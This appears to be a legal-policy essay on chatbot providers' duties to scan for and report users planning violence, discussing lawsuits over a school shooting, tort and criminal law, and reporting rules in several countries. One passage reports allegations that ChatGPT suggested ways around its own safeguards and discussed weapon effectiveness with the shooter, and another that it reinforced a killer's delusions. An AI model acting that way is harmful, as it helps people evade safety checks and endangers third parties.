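A person who has no duty to help can acquire one by starting to help. Under section 324A of the *Restatement*, the plaintiff must show that the defendant undertook a service for someone else, should have recognized that the service was necessary to protect third parties, and performed it carelessly. The plaintiff must also show at least one of three things: that the carelessness increased the danger, that the defendant had taken over a duty someone else owed the victim, or that somebody relied on the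 service. Plaintiffs would argue that a provider undertakes such a service when it scans chats for violence and employs investigators to assess the chats.

A provider can argue that it made nobody worse off. The victims would have been in the same danger if it had never scanned the chats, and they cannot have relied on a review team they had never heard of. Plaintiffs might reply that closing the account increased the danger by driving the user to a second account that nobody was watching. This is hard to prove, since the user might have gone on planning without any chatbot.

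A broad duty of this kind would also penalize the companies that try hardest to prevent harm, as the Prodigy ruling did. Courts could limit that effect by enforcing only specific promises. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), a woman's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her, and a Yahoo executive allegedly promised to have them removed. An appeals court held that Section 230 barred her claim that Yahoo had been negligent in undertaking to help her, but not a claim based on the promise itself.

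### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

All of these arguments bear on the lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

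| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | OpenAI's software flags her account for "gun violence activity and planning" | The flag is not in dispute; the wording comes from a complaint |
| June 2025 | OpenAI's investigators find a credible threat and recommend telling the police | Alleged |
| June 2025 | The company's global affairs team overrules them | Alleged; OpenAI denies that the team's head was involved |
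| June 2025 | OpenAI closes the account and does not tell the police | Admitted |
| After the ban | She opens a second account | Admitted; OpenAI says it did not know until after the shooting |
| February 10, 2026 | The shooting | Not in dispute |
| Spring 2026 | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologizes to the town | Not in dispute |
| April 2026 | The families of seven victims sue | Pending |
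| September 2, 2026 | People who were at the school file 30 more suits | Pending |
| September 2026 | OpenAI asks the court to dismiss the suits in favor of Canadian courts | No ruling had emerged by December 5 |
| September 21, 2026 | British Columbia announces its own suit in California | Pending |
| December 3, 2026 | A judge orders the chat logs unsealed | Release set for December 8 |

The central dispute is about what happened between the flag and the ban. According to the plaintiffs in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), OpenAI's investigators concluded that the chats "posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). The September suits also allege that the recommendation was overruled by Chris Lehane's global affairs team, which handles public relations and political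 relationships. In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege that Lehane or someone below him made the decision and that Altman ratified it, but only "on information and belief", meaning that they believe this without claiming firsthand knowledge.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the "original referral decision". He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him and that politics and public relations play no part. Kwon's statement leaves little doubt that someone at OpenAI considered a referral and decided against one. In the words Bond quotes, Kwon does not say whether the investigators recommended telling the police.

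That question matters for breach. If the investigators thought a referral unnecessary, the plaintiffs will have to show that no reasonable company would have agreed with them. If they recommended one and executives refused in order to protect the company's image, the plaintiffs could use OpenAI's own experts as evidence of what reasonable care required. The events would then resemble *Tarasoff*, in which a superior also stopped further action on a professional's warning.

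### What the chats are said to contain

The suits also accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting, and reports have described what ChatGPT told the shooter on her second account. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) summarizes an article in the American magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources. The article said that OpenAI closed her first account because she had sought advice about mass-killing scenarios at a famous shopping mall. On the second account, ChatGPT allegedly suggested ways around its own safeguards and then discussed how effective a gun would be indoors. A second Mother Jones article, in November, said that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device she had 3D-printed.

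If these reports are accurate, the chatbot's answers help the plaintiffs, because the case is then about creating a danger as well as keeping silent about one, and depends less on a special relationship. But the reported plan involved a famous mall, not a school in Tumbler Ridge, so OpenAI could argue under *Thompson* that it had no identifiable victim to warn. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI should have told the police, who needed only the user's name.

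The ChatGPT logs should settle some of these questions. The Canadian Press reports that OpenAI and Altman fought to keep them secret, but Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in San Francisco, found no compelling reason to seal all of them. She noted that much of the content was already public and that neither the RCMP nor British Columbia had asked for secrecy. She also found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law restricting the disclosure of electronic communications, applied to ChatGPT. The public version will omit only narrow parts, including advice about making weapons and explosives.

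Corley's ruling concerned public access, not liability. But she said one central issue was how ChatGPT responded to someone who had identified herself as "a minor struggling with mental health issues". This suggests she thinks the suits are about the model's answers as well as the failure to call the police.

### Why the country matters

OpenAI wants the Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits heard in British Columbia. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) quotes its argument that the shooting involves the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms rules and schools, and that local jurors are best placed to judge these matters. *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (MLex, 2026) reports its further argument that much of the evidence about causation is in the province, where a California court cannot compel witnesses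 to appear.

American judges can dismiss a case when a foreign court is adequate and much more convenient, and under *Piper Aircraft Co. v. Reyno* (1981) they give less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. This helps OpenAI, but the evidence about who decided not to call the police is mostly in California. The company also says that British Columbia's interest in the tragedy outweighs California's, but the province has chosen to sue in California. Its premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)). His attorney general, Niki Sharma, said the company had refused to share the shooter's chat history with the province (Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026)).

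OpenAI has argued for the other country's courts when that suited it. It wanted an American court to hear a copyright suit by Canadian news publishers, but Ontario's Court of Appeal rejected its challenge in November 2026 (The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026)). Companies often prefer whichever court costs them less. Canada's Supreme Court caps damages for pain and suffering, and the cap is now a little under half a million Canadian dollars. British Columbia's wrongful death law has traditionally compensated families for lost income rather than grief, so parents of a dead child recover little.

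The law of duty could also differ, although a California court might itself apply British Columbia's law. Canadian courts ask whether the harm was foreseeable and whether the parties' relationship was close enough to support a duty, and then whether policy weighs against one. In *Rankin (Rankin's Garage & Sales) v. J.J.* (2018), two teenagers took an unlocked car from a garage and crashed it, badly injuring one of them. Canada's Supreme Court held that the garage should have foreseen a theft, but that the evidence did not show it should have foreseen an injury from unsafe driving. OpenAI would find it harder to separate the risk it foresaw from the harm that occurred, because it closed the account over a danger of violence.

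Canadian and U.S. courts may also treat Altman's apology differently. He wrote that he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's Apology Act stops plaintiffs from using an apology to prove fault, while the U.S. *Federal Rules of Evidence* have no equivalent. In either country, expressing regret for a decision does not amount to admitting a legal duty to decide otherwise.

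### Would a call have prevented the shooting?

The plaintiffs must also show that a referral in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack in February 2026. After the attack, the RCMP said that officers had already visited the shooter's home several times over concerns about her mental health. About two years before the attack, they had seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner.

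OpenAI can argue that one more report would have changed little, since officers who had dealt with her in person had been unable to prevent the attack. The plaintiffs can argue that her history would have made the report more alarming. The police would have read her message about mass killing together with a record of mental-health calls and guns in the house, making it harder to dismiss as fantasy than the same message from an unknown teenager. They had also acted on their concerns before. The plaintiffs have the better argument on whether the police would have responded, but it is much less certain whether that response would have prevented the attack eight months later.

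Causation is hard to prove because several things had to go right. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the police would have acted on the report, a 60% chance that they would then have removed any guns, and a 70% chance that she would not have found another. Each step is more likely than not, but the combined chance is only about 34%, which is below the civil standard. Jurors do not usually multiply probabilities, and a police visit might have worked in other ways, such as by frightening her or getting her treatment. But the calculation helps explain why OpenAI wants testimony from local officers and doctors.

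A mistake by the police would not necessarily excuse OpenAI, because a harm can have more than one legal cause. The plaintiffs' second theory, that ChatGPT's later answers made the attack more likely or more deadly, does not depend on what the police did. It requires evidence that the answers influenced the attacker, and since she is dead, the chat log will be the main source.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had reinforced his delusions. His estate sued OpenAI in federal court and hers sued in state court, and Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit continue alongside the state one (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). He did not decide whether OpenAI owed a duty to Soelberg or Adams. A duty to Soelberg is easier to establish because he was OpenAI's customer,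 but the fact that he was the killer complicates his estate's claim. Adams was an innocent victim, but her estate's claim depends on what OpenAI owed to someone outside the conversation.

### From carelessness to crime

A crime of recklessness requires the defendant to have been aware of the risk, so a foreseeable risk is not enough. If the charge is based on a failure to act, the defendant must also have had a legal duty to act.

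Ford's acquittal of reckless homicide in 1980 shows how demanding this is. In August 1978, a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind on an Indiana highway, and three teenage girls died in the fire. Because a relevant change in the law had taken effect only about six weeks before the crash, prosecutors had to focus on whether Ford had recklessly failed to warn owners or repair the cars during that time. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents from evidence. Ford argued that it had been working on a recall and that any similar car would have burned in such a fast collision.

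Similar evidence about the Pinto succeeded in civil court. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages over another Pinto fire, finding evidence that managers had known of the danger and chosen not to pay for a fix. Evidence of internal warnings at a chatbot provider could likewise persuade a civil jury but not a criminal one.

*People v. Knoller* (2007), in which two dogs killed a neighbor in San Francisco, concerned a higher degree of fault. A jury convicted Marjorie Knoller of murder, but the trial judge overturned the verdict because he thought murder required her to know that her conduct would probably kill someone. An appeals court thought knowing that it risked serious injury was enough. California's supreme court rejected both views and required conscious disregard of a danger to life. Another judge later restored the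 murder conviction. Knoller's husband, who was away during the attack, was convicted of the lesser crime of involuntary manslaughter.

Knoller knew about these particular dogs and took one of them into the hallway anyway. An executive who knows only that some users are violent has a much vaguer awareness of danger. The allegations about Tumbler Ridge are more specific. If an executive read that investigators considered one user a credible threat, believed them, and kept quiet to protect the company's image, he would have been aware of a grave risk and had a poor reason for taking it. But OpenAI took away the user's account, so a prosecution would rest mainly on the failure to call the police. A prosecutor would need to show a legal duty to make that call, and the civil courts have not yet decided whether one exists.

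Under Canada's *Criminal Code*, criminal negligence covers anyone who shows "wanton or reckless disregard" for other people's lives, either by acting or by failing to perform a legal duty. Since 2004, prosecutors have been able to combine the conduct of several employees to prove an organization's negligence, if the responsible senior officer fell far below the expected standard of care. Parliament passed that rule after an explosion killed 26 miners at the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia. The rule would avoid the American dispute over collective knowledge, but prosecutors would still have to prove a legal duty to speak when the complaint is that a company stayed silent.

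Sharma asked the federal government in September 2026 for a "clearer pathway" to criminal accountability for AI companies, and Eby said charges should follow if the reports about the chats were accurate, according to The Canadian Press. The RCMP, whose investigation was still open, decides whether to pursue charges. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that a new offense could cover recklessness or willful blindness about what an AI program might do.

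### What the provider owed the guard

In the warehouse example, the guard's family would have trouble at the first stage. The provider had no relationship with the guard and did not know he existed. Arson foreseeably endangers anyone in the building, and the man's question about when the warehouse was empty implied that it sometimes was not. But a court following *Tarasoff* would also require a special relationship between the provider and the man, and a reviewer who read his questions and closed his account was not treating him or in charge of him.

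If a court found a duty, the family would still have to show that calling the police was the reasonable response to what the reviewer saw. The man had made no threat and said he was writing a novel. But his former partner was easy to identify, and sending him a short warning would have taken little effort. If the man was innocent, a warning might also have harmed his reputation. Reasonable reviewers could disagree, so this question would probably go to a jury. The failure to recognize the second account may be easier to criticize, since comparing cards and phones doesn't bring anyone to the attention of the police.

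The arson would not break the chain of causation, because the risk of arson is what would have made silence negligent. Causation is also simpler to show for the family than for the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs, since the fire came soon after the chats. After a warning, officers could have spoken to the man, and the owner could have told the guard. A man who worries about how investigators recognize arson might well give up once the police know his name.

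The claim about the explanation itself is much weaker on causation, because learning how investigators recognize arson might help someone escape punishment but does not help them burn a building. The family would have to prove that the man went ahead only because the answer made him think he would not be caught.

On these facts, a criminal charge of recklessness against the provider or the reviewer would fail, because neither clearly had a duty to call the police. The reviewer may also have sincerely thought that the man was a novelist. If the man had instead written that he would burn the warehouse on Friday even if the guard was inside, the civil case would become strong, because the guard would be an identifiable victim and a single call would have been an easy way to protect him. Prosecutors in a criminal case would still have to identify a law that required the reviewer to call.

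## What providers must monitor and report

No American federal law required the reviewer in the warehouse example to call the police. A legislature that wanted to change this would first have to choose among at least four kinds of duty.

A duty to scan requires a provider to check all users' conversations for wrongdoing, even when it suspects no one, which lawyers call general monitoring. A duty to act on notice begins only when someone tells the provider about a problem. A duty to report requires the provider to tell the authorities what it has found. A duty to keep a working safety process requires it to maintain filters, reviewers and crisis messages and show a regulator that they work, but leaves individual decisions to the provider.

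Scanning and reporting are separate duties, although public debate often treats them as one. If a company has to report criminal plans but doesn't have to scan for them, it can comply by never looking. A duty to scan alone would let a company watch a plan develop without telling anyone.

### Child abuse material in the United States

The strictest American reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2258A, an online provider must report any apparent offense involving child sexual abuse material of which it has actual knowledge to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit clearinghouse that forwards reports to the police. Congress extended the duty to child sex trafficking and online enticement in 2024. A provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for the first violation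 and up to $1 million for each later one.

The statute expressly does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material, so the number of reports depends heavily on how much each company searches. In 2023, Apple, which had abandoned a plan to scan its customers' photos, sent NCMEC 267 reports, while Facebook sent about 17.8 million.

OpenAI voluntarily looks for child sexual abuse material, and in November 2026 it released another detection tool, described in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. OpenAI sent NCMEC 126,597 reports in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*. The number of offenders is probably smaller, because OpenAI may send several reports about the same user or image.

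The statute may not cover chatbots. It applies to electronic communication services and remote computing services, terms it shares with the Stored Communications Act. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applied to ChatGPT. A chatbot company accused of failing to report abuse images could try to argue that the reporting statute doesn't apply to it either.

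Section 2258A does not require providers to report a planned shooting or fire. The Stored Communications Act allows, but does not require, the companies it covers to alert the authorities to an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury. In 2015, Senators Dianne Feinstein and Richard Burr introduced a bill, modeled on § 2258A, that would have required internet companies to report terrorist activity they knew about, but it never passed.

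Some states have instead required a safety process. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to maintain a protocol for users who express thoughts of suicide, and New York has a similar law. Neither law requires operators to call the police about a user who threatens someone else.

### Suspected threats to life in the European Union

The European Union adopted its Digital Services Act in October 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Article 8 rules out any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. Article 18 requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it becomes aware of information that makes it suspect that a crime threatening someone's life or safety has happened, is happening or is likely to happen.

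Suspicion is a low threshold, and the danger does not have to be imminent. If Article 18 had applied to the chats that OpenAI's staff reviewed in June 2025, the company would have struggled to justify not calling the police.

It is uncertain whether a chatbot is a hosting service, which the act defines as one that stores user-provided information at the user's request. A provider could argue that it sells answers and that storage is incidental. It could also point out that the model writes half of each conversation.

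The better view is that the provider hosts the user's messages, which are the ones most likely to reveal a plan. When ChatGPT saves a conversation so that the user can return to it, OpenAI is storing his messages for him, much as an email service does. The argument is weaker for a temporary chat, which the user has asked OpenAI not to save and which OpenAI keeps for a while for its own safety purposes.

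OpenAI's filings do not resolve this. Its *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the act, covers ChatGPT Search, and a search engine can be an intermediary without being a hosting service.

If Article 18 did apply in the warehouse example, whether the provider had to report the man would depend on what the reviewer believed. The provider would have to report him if she suspected that he was going to burn a building where people might be working, but not if she believed he was a novelist. Her note explaining why she closed the account would therefore be the main evidence of whether the provider had broken the law.

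The act does not stop companies from scanning voluntarily, and under Article 7, a company that does so in good faith does not lose its protection from liability for that reason alone. But a company that scans will form more suspicions that it has to report, so Article 18, like § 2258A, gives companies a reason not to scan. According to its preamble, the act also provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes, so a provider would have to justify its filters under data protection law.

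Hosting services must also let anyone notify them of illegal content. This rule works better for public posts than for chats, which outsiders rarely see. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful AI models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. These incidents can include deaths, so a report may come only after the crime.

### Illegal use in China

China's rules come closest to combining all four duties. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers a user engaging in illegal activity through its service must take action such as warning the user or ending their access, keep the records, and report to the authorities. Article 15 requires a channel for public complaints.

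These duties begin when a provider discovers something, but a technical document issued in February 2024 by China's national cybersecurity standards committee also calls on providers to look, by checking users' inputs with keywords or classifiers. Under the document, providers should suspend a user who enters illegal or harmful content three times in a row or five times in a day.

The Chinese duty is also much broader than the European one, because it covers illegal activity in general. Since that includes preparation for a crime, a Chinese provider in the warehouse example might have had to report the man by the third week. The measures also forbid content that undermines state power, so providers must report some dissidents under the same duty. Anyone who proposes a reporting duty has to consider which crimes it would cover, both now and under a later government.

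### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada's government introduced its Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, in June 2026, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. One division of the House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) covers chatbots, specifically publicly available AI systems that converse in a human-like way and that someone could use to simulate a sustained relationship, such as a friendship. ChatGPT probably meets this description even if most people use it for work. A service must also have a minimum number of users, which the government has not yet set, according to the law firm Torys' summary, *Bill C-34* (2026).

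Section 51 applies when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, or an intention to harm himself or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. The chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct him to a suitable crisis service where he can talk to a human being at that moment. The section does not require anyone to call the police.

It fits awkwardly with section 12, under which nothing in the bill requires operators to search proactively for harmful content. A chatbot can interrupt a user who announces a killing only if software checks what every user writes. The government could answer that the model already processes each message to reply to it. It could also say that section 12 concerns defined categories of content, such as incitement, rather than a user's statement of intent. In practice, an operator would still need an automated check on every conversation.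 The bill exempts private messages on social networks from its duties, but not conversations with a chatbot.

The man in the warehouse example would not set off the check, because he never expressed an intention to do anything.

The bill relies on guidance and disclosure for police referrals. Section 17 requires a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, to issue guidelines on when operators should notify the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They would cover content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. The guidelines would not require operators to report, but a plaintiff could cite them as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

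Under section 58, each operator must also give the Commission a safety plan describing its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police. The plan must include the number of notifications and the agencies that received them. The published version must omit the circumstances of each notification.

An operator that breaks these rules faces a penalty of up to 10 million Canadian dollars or 3% of its global revenue, whichever is greater. Each day of a continuing violation counts as a separate violation. An operator has a defense if it proves that it took due care. The bill's separate offenses carry no prison time, but fines for them can reach 20 million dollars or 5% of global revenue, according to Torys.

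None of this is law yet. By December 5, 2026, the House of Commons heritage committee had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*, 2026). The government has a majority, so it will decide which amendments succeed. Most of the debate has been about banning social media accounts for children under 16.

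The police guidelines could take a long time even after the bill passes. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) quotes an opposition member as saying that the government expects to need 12 to 18 months or more to get the regulator working. On that schedule, the guidelines might not appear before 2028.

### The thresholds companies have set

Until then, companies in Canada and the United States mostly decide for themselves when to report planned violence. At OpenAI, when a case looks serious after a first human review, staff investigate further and use structured criteria to assess the risk. Mental health and behavioral experts help with difficult cases.

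OpenAI has changed its published threshold since it closed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account. In August 2025, the company wrote that it "may" refer cases involving an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, Al-Sibai reported in the magazine Futurism. Many readers were angry to learn that OpenAI scanned their chats at all.

In February 2026, after the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had changed its criteria for referring users to police over the past several months. It can now refer a user who does not spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. According to a copy of the letter in the AI Incident Database, the company would now refer the account it had closed in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return (BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have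 reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). In April, it published its current threshold for referral, an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others".

The statement about the closed account is the best evidence that the threshold has really moved, since the published wording has changed little. But OpenAI made that statement knowing what the user later did. Saying that new criteria would have caught a famous case is much easier than estimating how many harmless users they would also catch.

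Anthropic has reported users too, including one in San Francisco who allegedly threatened its chief executive. According to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), the company has published no threshold for these referrals. Its privacy policy allows it to disclose personal data when it considers this necessary to protect someone's health or safety, but this gives users little idea of what would lead to a report. Meta has published a threshold in the rules for its social networks.

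| Rule | What triggers a report | Is a report required? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2025 | Imminent threat of serious physical harm to others | No, OpenAI "may" refer |
| OpenAI, April 2026 | Imminent and credible risk of harm to others | By the company's own policy |
| Meta's social networks | Genuine risk of physical harm or direct threat to public safety | By the company's own policy |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury | No, the regulator would issue guidelines |
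| EU Digital Services Act | Suspicion of a crime threatening life or safety | Yes, for hosting services |

OpenAI's rule is the only one of these that requires the danger to be imminent. A strict reading would exclude most planning, including chats that came eight months before an attack. OpenAI's more flexible criteria seem meant to loosen this requirement, but users and police must guess by how much.

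OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company gave no earlier figure and did not say how many referrals led to arrests. It has promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including particular statistics.

In the first half of the year, OpenAI sent NCMEC an average of about 63,000 reports per quarter, roughly 300 times as many. One reason is that software can compare an image with the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, while an intention to kill has no such fingerprint to match.

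### A filter for a billion users

A hypothetical example shows why it is hard to identify users who are planning violence. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A filter catches 90% of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 900 planners and about a million innocent people, so fewer than one in a thousand flagged users was flagged correctly.

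Human reviewers then read the flagged chats. If they dismiss 99% of the innocent users and none of the planners, about 10,000 innocent people and 900 planners remain. If the company refers them all to the police, about 8% of the people referred will be planners.

| Assumptions | Planners referred | Planners missed | Innocent people referred | Referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 900 | 100 | 10,000 | 8% |
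| No human review | 900 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.09% |
| Reviewers also dismiss a fifth of the flagged planners | 720 | 280 | 10,000 | 7% |
| 10,000 planners instead of 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 47% |
| Filter catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.001% | 500 | 500 | 100 | 83% |

The stricter filter in the last row makes referrals far more reliable, but it misses 500 planners instead of 100. Without a legal standard, each company can choose its own filter. A company that the public blames for every missed attack will prefer the one in the first row, while a company that fears angry customers will prefer the one in the last.

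Providers could staff this review, since a million flagged chats at five minutes each would keep about 40 people busy for a year. The assumption that reviewers can dismiss 99% of the innocent users is more doubtful, because the filter has already removed the easy cases and left the users whose messages look most like those of people planning crimes.

Calling the police may be justified even if only 8% of the people referred are planners. Suppose that half of the planners would otherwise kill someone, and that a police visit stops half of those. Each referral then prevents about 0.02 deaths on average, which is worth about $260,000 at $13 million a life. A visit costs the police far less than that. The more serious harm is to the innocent people who come under suspicion, about 11 for every planner. Whether that harm is acceptable depends a great deal on whether the police ask a few questions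 at the door or enter by force.

OpenAI's 200 referrals a quarter would come to about 800 a year, compared with 10,900 in the example. OpenAI may be using a stricter threshold or missing many planners, or there may be fewer planners than the example assumes. The figures it has published so far are not enough to tell which.

### Whether reporting should be mandatory

Supporters of a reporting duty object to leaving such decisions to a company that has its own interests at stake. If the law required reporting, investigators like those in the Tumbler Ridge case, whom executives allegedly overruled, could cite the requirement to managers worried about publicity. Prosecutors would also have a basis for charging a company that stayed silent, which they now lack because companies have no legal duty to speak.

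Supporters also point out that Canada already requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions, and internet companies to report child sexual abuse material. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, Diab, a Canadian law professor, replies that these examples are too different, because a bank or internet company reports something it has found, whereas a chatbot provider would have to predict what a person will do. Diab prefers voluntary standards that governments, companies, police and health professionals work out together.

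His distinction holds for most worrying chats, but not all. A reviewer who reads questions about an empty warehouse has to predict what the user will do. If the user writes "I will burn it on Friday", the reviewer has found a threat, and reporting it takes no more skill than reporting a strange bank transfer.

Diab's main objection is that providers lack context. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's history, health and access to weapons, while a provider sees only what the person types. In Tumbler Ridge, the police had that background but OpenAI did not.

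But the police had not seen the chats, and a report would have let them consider the chats alongside what they already knew. Missing context is a good reason for a company not to decide alone whether someone is dangerous or harmless.

Providers can make the problem worse by sending police only part of a conversation. In Darren Zhou's case in Florida, the police received two months of his messages to ChatGPT without its replies, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news report. In Brazil, police arrested a farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son, after OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information on. The farmer spent 54 days in custody, and his lawyer, who denies his guilt, complains that investigators also received only his side of the conversation (Rijo). Without the replies, nobody can tell whether a user raised an idea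 himself or went along with a story the chatbot suggested. A statute could require providers to send the whole exchange, and the guidelines under Bill C-34 could recommend it.

Over-reporting is harder to prevent. If a company can be fined for staying silent but not for reporting an innocent person, its lawyers will tell it to report whenever there is doubt. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that large fines for failing to report can make banks send so many reports that the important ones become hard to find. A law can reduce this pressure by punishing only knowing and willful failures, as § 2258A does. But companies tend to be more cautious than the law requires, and Facebook made its millions of reports under that same standard.

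*How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* (2024), from the Stanford Internet Observatory, found that police could not keep up with the reports from NCMEC and struggled to tell which ones would lead them to a child in danger. Vague reports about violent language could be even harder to handle, because officers cannot confirm what someone intends the way they can confirm that a picture shows abuse.

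One proposed remedy is an independent body whose threat-assessment specialists would sort the reports before the police saw them. Canada has a similar agency for suspicious bank transactions. Diab objects that the body would still have only fragments of conversation to work from, and that the system would still depend on companies scanning private chats. His point about scanning is weaker for OpenAI, which already scans chats. A duty to report only what staff have read would not require other providers to start scanning.

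The objection about chilled speech is that people will stop confiding in chatbots if they fear a police visit, possibly including people with violent thoughts who would have benefited from talking. Evidence from therapy gives this worry some support. Griffin Edwards, in *Doing Their Duty* (2014), compared American states and found that homicides rose by about 5% where the law required therapists to warn potential victims. He suggested that patients had become less open or that therapists had avoided dangerous ones. Comparisons between states can mislead, and a chatbot isn't a therapist, so the figure should not be applied directly to AI.

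A new law might also add little to users' fear of being reported, since OpenAI and Anthropic already report users by choice. The bigger change would be that no provider could promise customers not to report them. Some customers would then switch to models that run on their own computers, where no provider can flag their conversations.

In *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, written for McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, Owen and Hayes (2026) object to making reporting the priority. They warn that this raises constitutional and privacy concerns and neglects how companies design their chatbots. They would require companies to assess risks and publish plans for reducing them, with an independent regulator enforcing these requirements. Bill C-34 largely follows that approach. Had it been in force, OpenAI would have had to tell Canadians how it decides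 whom to report, but would not have been required to report the Tumbler Ridge shooter.

The objections are strong against a broad duty to report anything suspicious, and stronger against one that also requires scanning. In the United States, compelled scanning might count as a search by the government. The objections are much weaker against a narrow duty that begins when a trained employee has read the chats and concluded that a user probably means to kill or seriously injure someone. This duty would produce few reports, and most would concern people the company had already judged dangerous.

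A narrow duty would still give companies a reason to employ fewer reviewers, as § 2258A gives them a reason not to search. A legislature could add a duty to keep a working safety process, so that a provider could not comply by leaving its most serious flags unread. Under both duties, the reviewer in the warehouse example would not have had to call the police about a man who might be a novelist unless he had named the day of the fire and written that the guard would be inside.

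## Who may read the logs

If the reviewer in the warehouse example had called the police, the provider would have given them the man's chats voluntarily. Police can also get a log by searching the user's device, serving a warrant on the provider, or asking the provider for help in an emergency. Each route has its own rules, and a court may exclude evidence if the police break them.

### Four routes to the police

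Police can read a user's chats without going to the provider by searching the user's phone or laptop. Under *Riley v. California* (2014), they generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested, unless the owner consents. Ryan Schaefer, the Missouri student who smashed car windshields, gave officers his passcode, according to the police account in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026). But a phone shows only what the app shows its user, so police must get any flags or reviewers' notes from the company.

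Police can get those records by serving a warrant on the provider, even if the phone is locked or missing. A judge must first find probable cause, meaning a fair probability that the search will produce evidence of a crime. The warrant must describe what the police may take. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) reports that the FBI used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI.

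In an emergency, the police may ask for data without a warrant, but the company decides whether to provide it. Under its policy for government requests, OpenAI discloses data without a warrant only if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI reported that it received ten emergency requests in the second half of 2025 and disclosed data in response to one.

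When a company makes a referral, it contacts police who may never have heard of the user. The police can then use what the company sends them to get a warrant for the rest of the log.

### What the Stored Communications Act requires

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986, partly because it feared that the Constitution might not protect messages held by a computer company. The act covers electronic communication services, such as email providers, which let users send and receive messages, and remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. It limits what both may disclose and sets out what the police need to compel disclosure.

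| What the police want | What they generally need |
|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, IP address, session times | A subpoena, which does not require a judge's approval |
| Other account records | A court order based on specific facts showing that the records matter to an investigation |
| Messages and answers | A warrant |

The last row is stricter than the text of the act, which lets the police obtain some stored messages with a subpoena or court order. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held this unconstitutional for emails, and technology companies now commonly insist on a warrant. OpenAI requires a warrant or its equivalent for the content of chats. Pfefferkorn notes that xAI's policy is more ambiguous because it lists subpoenas among the kinds of legal process the company may accept.

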